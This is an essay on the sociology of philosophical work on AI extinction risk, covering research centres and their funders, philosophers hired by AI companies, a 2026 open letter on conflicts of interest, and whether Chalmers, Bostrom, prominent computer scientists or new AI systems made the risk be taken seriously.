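Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg wrote in his final report that a flexible, fast-moving institute had fitted badly into a slow bureaucracy, and admitted that its staff had put too little effort into university politics. Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research. In January 2023, Nick Bostrom had apologised for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s. This can't explain the 2020 freeze, but it may have made the institute harder to defend later.

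The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge began with a conversation between Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011. Price, an Australian philosopher known for his work on time and physics, was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told Price that he considered himself more likely to die in an accident involving AI than of cancer or heart disease. They founded the centre in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees, and Tallinn provided the initial funding. The centre studies engineered diseases and environmental collapse as well as AI. In 2018 its researchers joined others from Bostrom's institute and elsewhere in writing a widely read report on how criminals and governments could misuse AI.

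Price also became the first academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The centre's remit covered present harms from AI as well as distant ones.

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 under Hilary Greaves. It brought philosophers and economists together to study how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy was a major funder. Greaves and MacAskill wrote one of the main academic defences of longtermism at the institute. Thorstad was a fellow there, and in 2022 the institute published the first version of his case against an intelligence explosion as a working paper.

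That institute closed in 2025, but some of its work has moved to London. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that the London School of Economics has received $5.3 million for a Global Priorities Research Group. Its leaders, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, both worked at the Oxford institute. They plan to focus on the large-scale effects of AI, and also to study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings.

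### A fellowship and new places to publish

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the May 2023 statement on extinction. It also ran a philosophy fellowship that year, which brought a small group of academic philosophers to the city for several months to work on risks from AI. Open Philanthropy was the center's main funder.

Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" and Sharadin's paper on promoting goals came out of the fellowship, and both weaken Bostrom's case. Two other fellows, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argued that language agents make catastrophe less likely. Kirk-Giannini also wrote a more sympathetic review of the arguments for catastrophic risk with Bales and another fellow, William D'Alessandro.

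Kirk-Giannini and the center's director, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, then edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which appeared in 2025. It includes the papers by Gallow and Sharadin, Thorstad's paper on the singularity and Kasirzadeh's on accumulative risk. Chalmers had found the subject discussed mostly in internet forums and popular books, so a whole issue of a leading general philosophy journal was a considerable change. But the center, a small organisation, had supported some of the contributors, and its director was one of the editors.

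The journal *Philosophy of AI* began in 2025. Its first volume contained "AI Survival Stories" by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, and a commentary on it by Vredenburgh. A specialist journal like this can publish an argument about extinction together with a reply, which general journals seldom have room to do.

Seth Lazar, now at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the field still lacks a community. He says that work on AI has often been at the margins of philosophy and that many who do it have had to teach themselves (quoted in Weinberg, 2026, *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*). Lazar is the executive editor of a new annual series with an associated conference in Washington. He considers the conference especially important now that an AI system can produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one attempt.

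### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, grew out of the effective altruism movement. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures also funds the new group in London. Tallinn donates separately but supports many of the same causes.

| Body | Years | Leading philosophers | Major funders |
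|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005–2024 | Bostrom | Martin, later Open Philanthropy |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012– | Price | Tallinn |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016– | Price | Leverhulme Trust |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2018–2025 | Greaves | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety's fellowship | 2023 | Gallow, Sharadin, Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini | Open Philanthropy |
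| Global Priorities Research Group | 2026– | Mogensen, Thomas | Good Ventures |

Donors close to effective altruism were important to five of these six bodies. This count doesn't measure their share of the funding, because the budgets differ and most of the bodies had other funders too. The table leaves out everyone who wrote about the subject from an ordinary university post, including Chalmers, Dennett, Searle and Floridi. Donors mattered most to researchers who worked on extinction full time.

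Gebru and Torres criticise this funding as part of an ideology. In a comment on *NYT* (2026), a Daily Nous post about a newspaper feature on philosophers and AI, Jade Schiff worried that effective altruism seemed "baked into" the whole field and brought questionable baggage. Ciurria (2025) argues more generally that donations may bias philosophers towards wealthy donors' views.

A technology billionaire who pays for research on how AI could kill everyone may be protecting his business, though this isn't obvious. Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, suggests in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (Kumar 2026) that companies may fund research on existential risk because it makes their technology look powerful enough to change history. A warning can therefore suit a company's interests, and readers can't tell whom a paper helps just from whether it is for or against AI.

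### Philosophers in AI companies

In the summer of 2026, newspapers and magazines reported that AI companies were hiring philosophers in large numbers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had encouraged the idea by saying, without giving a number, that the company had just hired "a whole bunch of them". The University of York quotes the remark in *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

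In March 2026, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) named four philosophers at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel, Bales and Kasirzadeh. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and the character of its models. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) adds Henry Shevlin at DeepMind, bringing the totals to five at Anthropic and six at DeepMind.

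These lists are incomplete, partly because they depend on who counts as a philosopher. In the comments on the Daily Nous list, Chalmers added a lawyer at Anthropic who had started but not finished a philosophy doctorate, a policy specialist at Meta and a chip modeller at ASML. Part-time work is even harder to count. Samuel Elgin wrote in the same comments that he does some consulting for AI firms. He gives a program a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its answer and reports on how well it reasoned. Another commenter does the same, possibly for the same company.

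Even so, the two companies have about a dozen known permanent jobs for philosophers. Benjamin Sutherland, who wrote about the hiring for *The Economist*, admitted in an NPR interview that he hadn't been able to get good figures (WEKU, *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, 2026). He thought the philosophers held fairly senior positions and pointed out that they write the "constitutions" that set out how a model should behave. A few people in such positions could influence AI a good deal without noticeably affecting the job market.

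Brian Leiter, a philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, a blog about the profession, was scornful of the article, in which *The Economist* quoted Floridi as saying that philosophy departments were "haemorrhaging" staff. In *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers*, Leiter calls this "obviously nonsense", since there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than jobs for them, and asks for figures. Aaron Kagan, who has a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at several technology firms, also disputes the press account in a guest post, *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake* (Kagan).

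Some of the evidence for a boom covers everyone with a philosophy degree, whereas the people on the lists mostly have doctorates. Steinbauer (2026), in *August/September 2026*, a news column in *Philosophy Now*, reports a "jobs bonanza". The figures behind such stories come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which put unemployment among American philosophy graduates at 5.1 per cent in 2024, against 7 per cent for computer science. Times Higher Education's *The AI era is exactly the wrong time to be closing a philosophy programme* cites them too, though it grants that there may be no mass hiring. The figures date from two years before the reported boom, and a dozen jobs could hardly have affected them.

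The reported salaries are also a doubtful guide to most careers. According to *Media Report on AI and Philosophy* (2026), the *Washington Times* looked into reports of philosophy graduates earning up to $400,000 at AI companies and played them down. Observer gives a median wage of $65,000 for people with bachelor's degrees in philosophy and religion, $5,000 below the figure for all graduates.

Most of the known jobs do not deal directly with extinction. Askell and Carlsmith work on how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, behaves. Shevlin's subjects at DeepMind include machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for general AI. The Australian philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who once taught Shevlin, told Observer that the companies were hiring good people who probe the issues, and not just public-relations types.

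In the debate about extinction, which philosophers have moved to AI companies matters more than how many have. Carlsmith's estimates of the risk date from 2021 and 2022, before he joined Anthropic in 2025. If he published a new estimate now, higher or lower, readers would want to know where he worked.

### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, philosophers of science at the University of California, published an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require authors to disclose any conflict of interest that could reasonably appear to relate to their research.

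Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications by philosophers* (2026) reproduces the letter's main passage, which lists the conflicts to be disclosed. Financial conflicts include jobs, consulting, grants and investments in relevant companies. Non-financial ones include past affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Kumar reports that the letter also calls for retroactive disclosures, and for the same practice in all externally funded research. It therefore covers funding from charities such as Open Philanthropy as well as from AI companies.

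O'Connor and Callender explain their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. After scientists showed that cigarettes cause lung cancer, tobacco companies protected their sales for decades by influencing research, and other industries have copied them. A company can do this without paying anyone to lie, by funding only research that is likely to help it. A soft-drink company, for instance, can pay for honest studies of exercise to draw attention away from sugar. Medical journals responded with strict disclosure rules. Philosophy never developed such rules, partly because there used to be little private money in it.

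Kumar accepts the case for disclosure, although he thinks that listing close personal relationships and requiring retroactive disclosure go too far. He rejects the objection that readers can check a philosopher's arguments, and that a sound argument is still sound if Anthropic paid for it. A philosopher with a sponsor might ask only convenient questions, give weak objections plenty of space and dismiss strong ones in a sentence, or claim a little more than the argument supports. Readers can't easily see these choices, any more than they can see which data a scientist left out.

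Kumar's main complaint is that O'Connor and Callender have the direction of bias wrong. He says the vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative about AI, because journals prefer criticism and grants go to people who find problems. He adds that academics have reasons to resent a technology that helps students cheat and might lower the status of intellectuals. On his view, a few enthusiasts with company money make the literature slightly less lopsided. He also thinks the letter overlooks the Mellon Foundation, a dominant funder of the humanities that has prioritized social justice in all its grants since 2020. Kumar discloses that a grant partly from the John Templeton Foundation supported his essay.

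Callender answers that biased work can do harm even when there isn't much of it. Public and non-profit sources funded most of the research that linked smoking to cancer, yet the tobacco companies' strategy still worked. A handful of scientists had an enormous effect on climate change denial. Industry-funded papers can matter a great deal once lobbyists show them to legislators. Kumar replies that professional and social pressures still distort philosophy more. Neither measures the size of these effects, and both could be right, since a literature can lean against AI while company money changes which papers reach lawmakers.

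Other philosophers were more worried about what disclosure would lead to. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked whether journals would eventually refuse to consider work with industry connections. Callender replied that he and O'Connor were advocating transparency, not disassociation, though he personally thinks disassociation is warranted in special cases such as tobacco. He also mentioned intermediate steps, such as the University of California's policy of allowing tobacco money but subjecting it to a special review.

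Kumar was not reassured. He says signatories who think AI companies are as harmful as tobacco companies have no reason to stop at disclosure. This is a fair point about some signatories, but it isn't an objection to the rule itself, because journals could adopt it without going further.

Patrick Lin signed the letter and raised practical difficulties. He asked whether philosophers must disclose that an AI conference paid for their flight, and whether it would matter if the sponsor were Elon Musk. O'Connor thinks philosophers clearly should disclose travel gifts. Lin replied that conference travel is a normal part of academic work, and that the policies of *Science* and *Nature* don't mention travel support. He also asked why the rule shouldn't cover reviewers and editors, who decide what gets published. That question is hard to avoid in a small field such as AI safety, where the few people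 qualified to review a paper may share a funder with its author.

The letter had about 170 signatures when O'Connor and Callender's article appeared. A representative of *The Journal of Philosophy* said its editors would consider the letter before reopening submissions the following month. As of late October 2026, no philosophy journal appears to have announced a new policy in response. Some already had rules; *Philosophical Studies*, for example, belongs to Springer, which asks authors to declare competing interests.

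### Whether money changed anyone's conclusions

No study appears to show that funding has changed philosophers' conclusions about existential risk. Critics mostly cite evidence from other fields. Ciurria, for instance, quotes research on hundreds of thousands of American doctors, in which even a meal worth less than $20 shifted prescribing towards the company that paid for it. Philosophers are probably not immune to such influence, but the size of the effect could be very different, because a doctor chooses between similar drugs many times a week, while a philosopher who defends a view in print has to answer critics.

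O'Connor and Callender don't claim to have proof either. They say that some people fear industry has captured AI ethics, and that this "may or may not be right". Other writers describe how it could happen. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues discuss "ethics-washing", in which a firm or government consults ethicists mainly to look responsible, and point out that the ethicists may be unable to tell. Crooked Timber's *The ethics of collaborations between academia and commercial parties* says the practice seems especially strong in AI research, where companies have plenty of money and public funding is scarce. A company could benefit from ethics-washing even if its money didn't change what the ethicists wrote.

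Donors close to effective altruism supported Thorstad while he was arguing that there will be no intelligence explosion, and Gallow and Sharadin while they were criticising instrumental convergence. These are among the best criticisms of the case for existential risk, so the funding is some evidence against the cruder charge that these donors buy conclusions.

Funding can change the balance of views in a literature without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 20 philosophers write one paper each a year, and half of them think the risk from AI is serious. If a donor gives five of the worried ones enough time to write three papers each, the worried group produces 20 papers and the others still produce 10, so the share of worried papers rises from a half to two-thirds. A disclosure rule would show readers which 15 papers were funded, but it wouldn't give the other group time to write more.

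Researchers could look for a direct effect of fellowships by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, to see whether their published views on the risk diverged over the next few years. The groups would be small, so only a large effect would be detectable, and funders would have to release their lists of unsuccessful applicants.

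## Whether prominent scholars changed how seriously the risk is taken

Donors can pay more philosophers to write about existential risk, but that doesn't explain why anyone else would take them seriously. Many people credit Chalmers with making the singularity respectable among philosophers, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with bringing the worry to donors and engineers, and leading computer scientists with later telling the public that the worry was justified. These explanations are plausible, but AI systems improved enormously over the same years, and that progress would have drawn attention to the subject even without these people's work.

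### Job advertisements

Philosophy departments increasingly want to hire people who work on AI. In *AI in the philosophy job market*, Lassiter (2026) searched for "AI" and related terms, such as "machine learning", "robotics" and "language model", in the ads on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy jobs in English-speaking countries. The share of ads that mentioned AI rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025.

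Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University, also estimated his errors. About 11 per cent of the ads he counted probably had nothing to do with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 19), and most of those were from before 2019. He puts the rate of missed AI ads at about 2 per cent (interval 1 to 4). He treats each year's figure as uncertain by 10 to 15 per cent of its value, so the true share for 2025 could be from about 13.6 to 18.4 per cent.

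Lassiter probably missed more AI ads than he wrongly included, so the real rise may be slightly larger than he reports. He thinks the false hits matter more, but he estimates that he missed 100 to 280 ads over the whole period, and there would be 100 false hits only if he had counted more than 900 AI ads. His averages in *Secondary job cycle January June 2024* add up to about 520 fixed-term and tenure-track ads a year, or some 6,800 over thirteen years. Nine hundred AI ads would be 13 per cent of those, which is hard to reconcile with a share that rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

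The count is a poor measure of concern about extinction, because it covers every kind of AI. An ad for someone to teach the ethics of hiring software counts the same as an ad for an expert on superintelligence, and a department could place either without believing that AI is dangerous.

The share of ads that mention AI also depends on how many other jobs are advertised. It peaked in 2020, fell, and didn't recover until 2023. Lassiter suggests that the pandemic and the launch of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, caused the peak. The pandemic is the better explanation. According to Daily Nous' *Much Fewer Academic Philosophy Jobs Advertised This Season* (2020), PhilJobs had carried 126 ads by early November 2020, compared with 267 by the same point in 2019. If 13 ads had mentioned AI in each year, their share would have risen from 5 to 10 per cent without any department becoming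 more interested. Tenure-track ads fell by 73 per cent while postdoctoral ads hardly fell, so any field that hired mostly postdocs would also have increased its share. GPT-3 came out in the middle of 2020, which left departments little time to plan a post around it.

Meyvis (2026), in *AI and the job market for philosophers*, raises the same doubt about the latest figures. He reads one of Lassiter's charts as showing that the AI share rose between 2023 and 2025 because there were fewer jobs overall, not because there were more AI jobs. He may well be right. The American Historical Association reports that it advertised the fewest tenure-line history jobs last year since the pandemic, and philosophy departments face many of the same pressures. But Lassiter's earlier analysis describes fixed-term ads as growing faster than tenure-track ones over the ten years to mid-2024. That doesn't sound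 like a shrinking market, though the analysis ends too early to settle the matter.

Even if Meyvis is right about those two years, the long-term rise is real. If the number of AI ads had stayed the same, the total number of ads would have had to fall to a sixteenth of its 2013 level for the AI share to rise from 1 to 16 per cent.

The long rise may have causes other than philosophers taking the risk more seriously. The editor of Daily Nous, in a preface to Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, calls much of the activity "catch-up", as the philosophy of AI grows to the size of other applied fields such as bioethics. Readers of the post pointed to outside funding and student demand for courses on AI. One reader added that the people hired now will have to publish on AI and will train students in it, so even a short boom could change what philosophers write about for a long time.

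Brian Leiter says in *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (Leiter Reports, 2026) that more than 20 per cent of ads now mention AI, though the figure covers only part of 2026. He expects many weak appointments, because few philosophers know the area. Meyvis is more hopeful, since hardly anyone has long experience of generative AI and somebody has to do the philosophical work. If Leiter is right about the shortage, it counts a little against the view that Chalmers and Bostrom changed how seriously philosophers take the risk. If they had inspired a generation of philosophers, departments should by now have plenty of specialists to choose from.

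### Papers, surveys and signatures

Publication counts are more direct evidence, though the best-known ones cover human extinction from any cause. In the Scopus searches that Bostrom and *Endgame Philosophy* reported, papers on human extinction at least doubled between 2013 and 2020. Papers on dung beetles, which Bostrom chose as a joke comparison, rose 2.3-fold over the same period. They are a fairly good control, since both counts would rise if the database simply grew. So in the six years after *Superintelligence* appeared, academic work on human extinction may have grown hardly faster than work on dung beetles. This comparison is tentative because the totals are small and the two searches may have differed. The closest thing to a count for AI in particular is the 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed.

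The two large surveys of philosophers that Chalmers helped run, in 2009 and 2020, don't supply the missing baseline for how seriously philosophers took the risk, because neither included a question about whether AI might end humanity. Both included a question about the teletransporter, and the 2020 survey also had one about uploading.

The May 2023 statement on extinction is the most direct evidence of what particular philosophers were willing to say. More than 350 people had signed it when it appeared, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). A copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) from the following day lists at least 26 philosophers. Twenty have philosophy in their job titles, including Chalmers, Dennett, Peter Railton, Andy Clark and David Wallace. The other six are Price, MacAskill, Ord, Goldstein, Kasirzadeh and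 Vold. A later copy adds Peter Singer, probably the best-known living moral philosopher.

This impressive list would have been hard to imagine in 2010. But the signatories are not a representative sample of philosophers, and at least three of them (Goldstein, Sharadin and Kirk-Giannini) held the center's own fellowship the year they signed.

Signing the one-sentence statement also commits a person to rather little. Someone can agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority without thinking that the risk is high or that Bostrom has explained it correctly. Goldstein, Sharadin and Kirk-Giannini, for example, have published arguments that weaken the case for catastrophe. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and then explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not of the word "extinction".

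The list also does not show who had changed their minds. The center wanted to publicize that a growing number of experts already took the most severe risks seriously, and it said people found it hard to voice such concerns. Some signatories may have been worried for years but waited to speak until others would join them.

Dennett is a clearer case because his views are on record. He was dismissive of the singularity in 2012 and again in 2015, when he compared it to an urban legend. In 2023 he signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. He could have done so without believing in an intelligence explosion, since the statement doesn't mention one. But by the time he wrote the 2015 essay, he had already replied to Chalmers in print and *Superintelligence* had been out for months, so whatever persuaded him to sign probably came later.

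### What each explanation predicts

Four things could have made people take the risk more seriously, and they happened at different times. If one of them was the main cause, we should see a particular pattern.

| Main cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Chalmers's standing, from 2010 | Philosophers write much more about the danger in the early 2010s, before AI researchers or the public take much interest |
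| Bostrom's book, from 2014 | Attention jumps in 2014–2016 among the people who read about it, whatever AI systems can do at the time |
| Computer scientists who spoke out, from 2013 | Opinion shifts after Stuart Russell's warnings, and again after those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2023 |
| New AI systems, from late 2022 | People who have known the arguments for years change their views within months |

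Timing is more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. An influence can take years to show, particularly in a field where a journal may take two years to publish a paper. The last two causes arrived almost together, which makes 2023 the hardest year to interpret.

### Chalmers and the philosophers

The 2012 symposium would not have happened without Chalmers's article, since most of the commentaries were replies to it. Good had published much the same argument in 1965, and Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since 1998, but neither got 26 articles in response. Chalmers's reputation must have helped, but it was not the only factor. He also stated the argument more carefully than Good had, and the organisers invited some of the replies.

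When the journal announced its plans, one reader of an internet forum predicted that most of the responses would be negative or would try to play the subject down. By Chalmers's own classification, however, more of the articles were sympathetic than sceptical. Another reader hoped the issue would help junior academics who were already interested in the subject but didn't feel free to publish on it. If so, a famous philosopher could change a field without persuading anybody, by making the topic safe for people who already care about it.

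Few philosophers wrote about the danger in the years just after Chalmers's 2010 paper, which suggests that it didn't lead many of them to take the risk more seriously. Hardly any of the 2012 commentaries were about keeping a singularity safe, and no philosopher wrote or co-wrote any of those. Apart from Bostrom's own work, the main papers by philosophers on whether AI could end humanity came around a decade later. Carlsmith, Müller and Cannon, and Vold and Harris all wrote in 2021, Thorstad's working paper followed in 2022, and Gallow's and Kasirzadeh's papers came out in 2024. The time it takes to train new philosophers probably doesn't explain the whole delay, since a student who read Chalmers in the first year of a doctorate in 2010 could easily have been publishing by 2018.

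Chalmers influenced the later debate by supplying its terms. The proportionality thesis, Thorstad's main target, comes from Chalmers, as does the practice of asking a critic which premise is false. But this influence didn't necessarily make people more worried. Thorstad took the argument seriously enough to write a long paper about it and concluded that it fails.

Singularity enthusiasts also had some influence on philosophers. Chalmers started working on the subject in earnest after he was invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, so the enthusiasts whom philosophers had ignored deserve some credit for his later work on it.

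### Bostrom and the AI researchers

*Superintelligence* had a much larger audience. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential safety in AI, report that it got a fair amount of media coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. They write that this publicity "may have contributed" to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed. Their claim is cautious, even though they are sympathetic to the field and Whittlestone signed the 2023 statement. They also mention the obvious rival explanation that neural networks had begun to improve very quickly in 2012, two years before the book came out.

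The best evidence for the book's effect is Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute, which used it for research grants on keeping AI beneficial. One grant went to the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who studied how machines could make ethical decisions, a much nearer problem than superintelligence.

But part of what people attribute to the book had started earlier. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) lists Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking among the public figures who warned about superintelligent AI after the book came out. Hawking had already published a warning with Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark in April 2014, a few months before the book. Price, Tallinn and Rees had founded their Cambridge centre in 2012.

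Rees shows how mixed these histories are. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he placed Vinge and Kurzweil on or beyond "the visionary fringe", as Burden and colleagues recount, and later in the book he compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. In 2012 he helped start a centre that studied AI among other dangers, and in 2023 he signed the statement. *Superintelligence* and ChatGPT both came out after 2012, so neither can explain his role in starting the centre. He may not have changed his mind about the singularity, since one can worry about AI without expecting a singularity.

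AI researchers were harder to persuade than donors. Conitzer heard Bostrom speak at one of the field's main conferences, in Phoenix in 2016, and thought him the conference's most controversial speaker in recent memory. Afterwards Conitzer saw people complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others urged open-mindedness, but Conitzer saw nobody endorse Bostrom's ideas, and he assumed most researchers shrugged and went back to work.

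The objections at the conference were partly about method. Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew sympathetic laughter when he said the talk was blissfully free of data, though he granted that this was due to the nature of the problem. Tom Dietterich, the president of the field's main professional association, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of the structure of DNA by discussing only how someone might abuse it. Conitzer liked Vardi's comparison but noted that it also gives a reason for concern, because unforeseeable progress will bring unforeseen dangers.

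Conitzer attributes the hostility to the history of his field. Researchers in the 1950s had promised far too much, funding had collapsed more than once, and those who stayed learned to keep to narrow problems and measurable results. Some avoided the label "AI". A philosopher who talked about the end of humanity reminded them of the kind of talk that had once ruined their reputation. Money was also at issue. During the conference, speakers at another scientific meeting called for a tenth of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's effects on society.

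A researcher who was entering machine learning at about that time similarly remembers that colleagues often dismissed the book as "philosophy". Both witnesses have a stake in the matter, since Conitzer had one of the Musk-funded grants and the other man wanted his colleagues to worry more. But their accounts agree, and Conitzer wrote his within months of the events.

Being a philosopher gave Chalmers authority among philosophers but seems to have counted against Bostrom among AI researchers. If Bostrom's book had been the main cause of AI researchers' later concern, more of them should have become concerned in 2015 and 2016, when they were constantly hearing about it. The book did get them to argue about the subject publicly at their own conference, which Good and Vinge had not managed to do.

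### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

AI researchers may have discounted Bostrom because he was an outsider, but that would not apply to Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. Russell raised the danger at a conference panel in 2013 and kept raising it, though the same memoir suggests that this changed less than one might expect. Many of the younger researchers worked on neural networks and thought of him as a representative of an older style of AI. By this account, Bengio moved from dismissing the concern to calling it legitimate but less pressing than other problems.

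Russell's experience is the closest thing to a test of whether a scholar's authority could persuade the field to take the risk seriously without the new AI systems. He had excellent credentials and the arguments were available, but the field's view of the risk did not change.

Ten years later Hinton and Bengio, two of the three computer scientists who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, gave similar warnings, which had a much greater effect. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) opens with them and describes them as the two most cited computer scientists. Its list of notable signatories includes company heads, textbook authors and a former president of Estonia but no philosophers, although Chalmers and Dennett had both signed. The organisers evidently chose names they thought would impress journalists.

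Hinton changed his mind in response to the new AI systems. When he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, he said that he had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He did not say that Bostrom's argument had persuaded him. If the new systems changed Hinton's mind and he then changed the public's, the systems were the earlier cause, and Hinton was one of the ways they had their effect. This complicates the explanation that Russell was simply the wrong insider and that neural-network researchers were waiting to hear from one of their own.

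Ordinary researchers' views may have changed less than famous researchers' public statements. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published machine-learning papers in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and again in late 2023, and asked how likely advanced AI was to turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5 per cent all three times. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited replied, and the median could stay the same even if views at the extremes changed considerably. Still, the result fits poorly with every explanation in the table, because by this measure neither *Superintelligence* nor ChatGPT made the typical researcher more worried. Perhaps many had privately put the risk at a few per cent all along, and it became more acceptable to say so.

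### The systems themselves

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and its more capable successor, GPT-4, the following March. The statement on extinction came two and a half months later. This timing is the best evidence that these systems helped prompt it, because the arguments behind the statement were at least nine years old and some signatories had known them for longer.

Conitzer is one of them. In 2016 he wrote that AI researchers couldn't see how to deal usefully with the notion of superintelligence, but he also warned that those who knew most about AI could not be complacent. Signing in 2023, once there was evidence to point to, was therefore a small change in his position. Dennett's position changed more at the same time.

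The public also seems to have become concerned early. The center's press release mentions a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. The poll was finished before the statement appeared, so the statement can't have caused this result. But the poll followed several months of ChatGPT and a good deal of press coverage of the call for a six-month pause, so it doesn't show whether people were responding to the technology or to what others were saying about it.

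ChatGPT and later systems can't fully explain philosophers' interest in AI risk, which was already growing slowly before ChatGPT. The philosophers' papers of 2021 and Open Philanthropy's large grant to Bostrom's institute came before it, and the rise in job ads had begun long before. Bostrom, the donors, and the progress of neural networks since 2012 probably best explain this earlier growth, though nobody knows how much each contributed.

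A second problem with crediting the AI systems alone is that a chatbot doesn't come with an argument that it will kill everyone. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman (2026) describes fits of dread that began with the release of ChatGPT and strike him about once a week. He now works on alignment, but in the essay he dreads that everyone will lose their jobs. Someone who met the new systems without having heard of Bostrom might well have worried about work, cheating students or fake videos, and many people did.

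So people may have become worried when they did because of the systems, but some of them may have got their particular worry from the earlier writers. When the center looked for a sentence that hundreds of eminent people could sign, it chose one about extinction, a subject Bostrom and his colleagues had been writing about for twenty years. Journalists still quote him. Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers*, a report on the demand for philosophers in AI companies, ends with his 2014 remark that we now have "philosophy with a deadline". Even on extinction, Bostrom wasn't indispensable, since Vinge had warned of it in 1993, but far fewer people had read Vinge.

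In The Irish Times in September 2026, the writer Mark O'Connell recalls spending some months about ten years earlier with people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and whose figurehead was Bostrom. He says that their ideas are no longer remotely fringe. He was responding to a wave of alarmed headlines that began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and put the chance that AI would kill us all by the end of the decade at about 10 per cent. Many philosophers have given higher probabilities over longer periods without making the front page. By 2026, the public seems to have paid most attention to people who had worked on AI.

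O'Connell was not convinced ten years ago that the danger is real and still isn't, though he has heard the arguments from the people who made them and has watched the systems arrive. He thinks the talk of apocalypse helps companies attract investors, and he reads the paperclip maximizer as a metaphor for capitalism. An idea can become familiar to everybody while many people still think it is wrong, so a count of headlines or job ads would not show how many people accept it.

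### How one could find out

In the simplest study, researchers would take every article in, say, forty philosophy journals since 2005, mark those that discuss whether AI might end humanity, and record whether each treats the danger as serious, doubtful or absurd. They would also need a comparison topic that *Superintelligence* was unlikely to affect, such as nuclear war. Suppose that articles on AI and extinction rose from 2 to 6 per thousand after 2014, while articles on nuclear war rose from 2 to 4. General interest in catastrophe would then account for about half of the increase, and the book for at most the other half. Even half would be a generous estimate of the book's effect, because neural networks were improving at the same time.

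Citations would help to trace who had read whom, but they need sorting. Many people cite Chalmers's 2010 article for what it says about uploading or consciousness, and many mention *Superintelligence* only in their first sentence. Old syllabuses might be better evidence because they are dated and show what a lecturer chose to assign at the time, such as Bostrom in 2015, without relying on anyone's memory. Asking the signatories of 2023 when they became worried would be easier but less reliable, because people tend to remember holding their current views for longer than they have.

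The translations of *Superintelligence* offer another test of the book's influence, because they came out in different years, whereas ChatGPT reached most countries at about the same time. If concern among philosophers who publish mainly in Korean or Polish rose only after the book appeared in their language, that would be evidence that the book, rather than advances in AI, caused the increase. But publishers choose to translate books that they expect to sell, so a translation may follow local interest as well as create it. Many philosophers would also have read the original in English.

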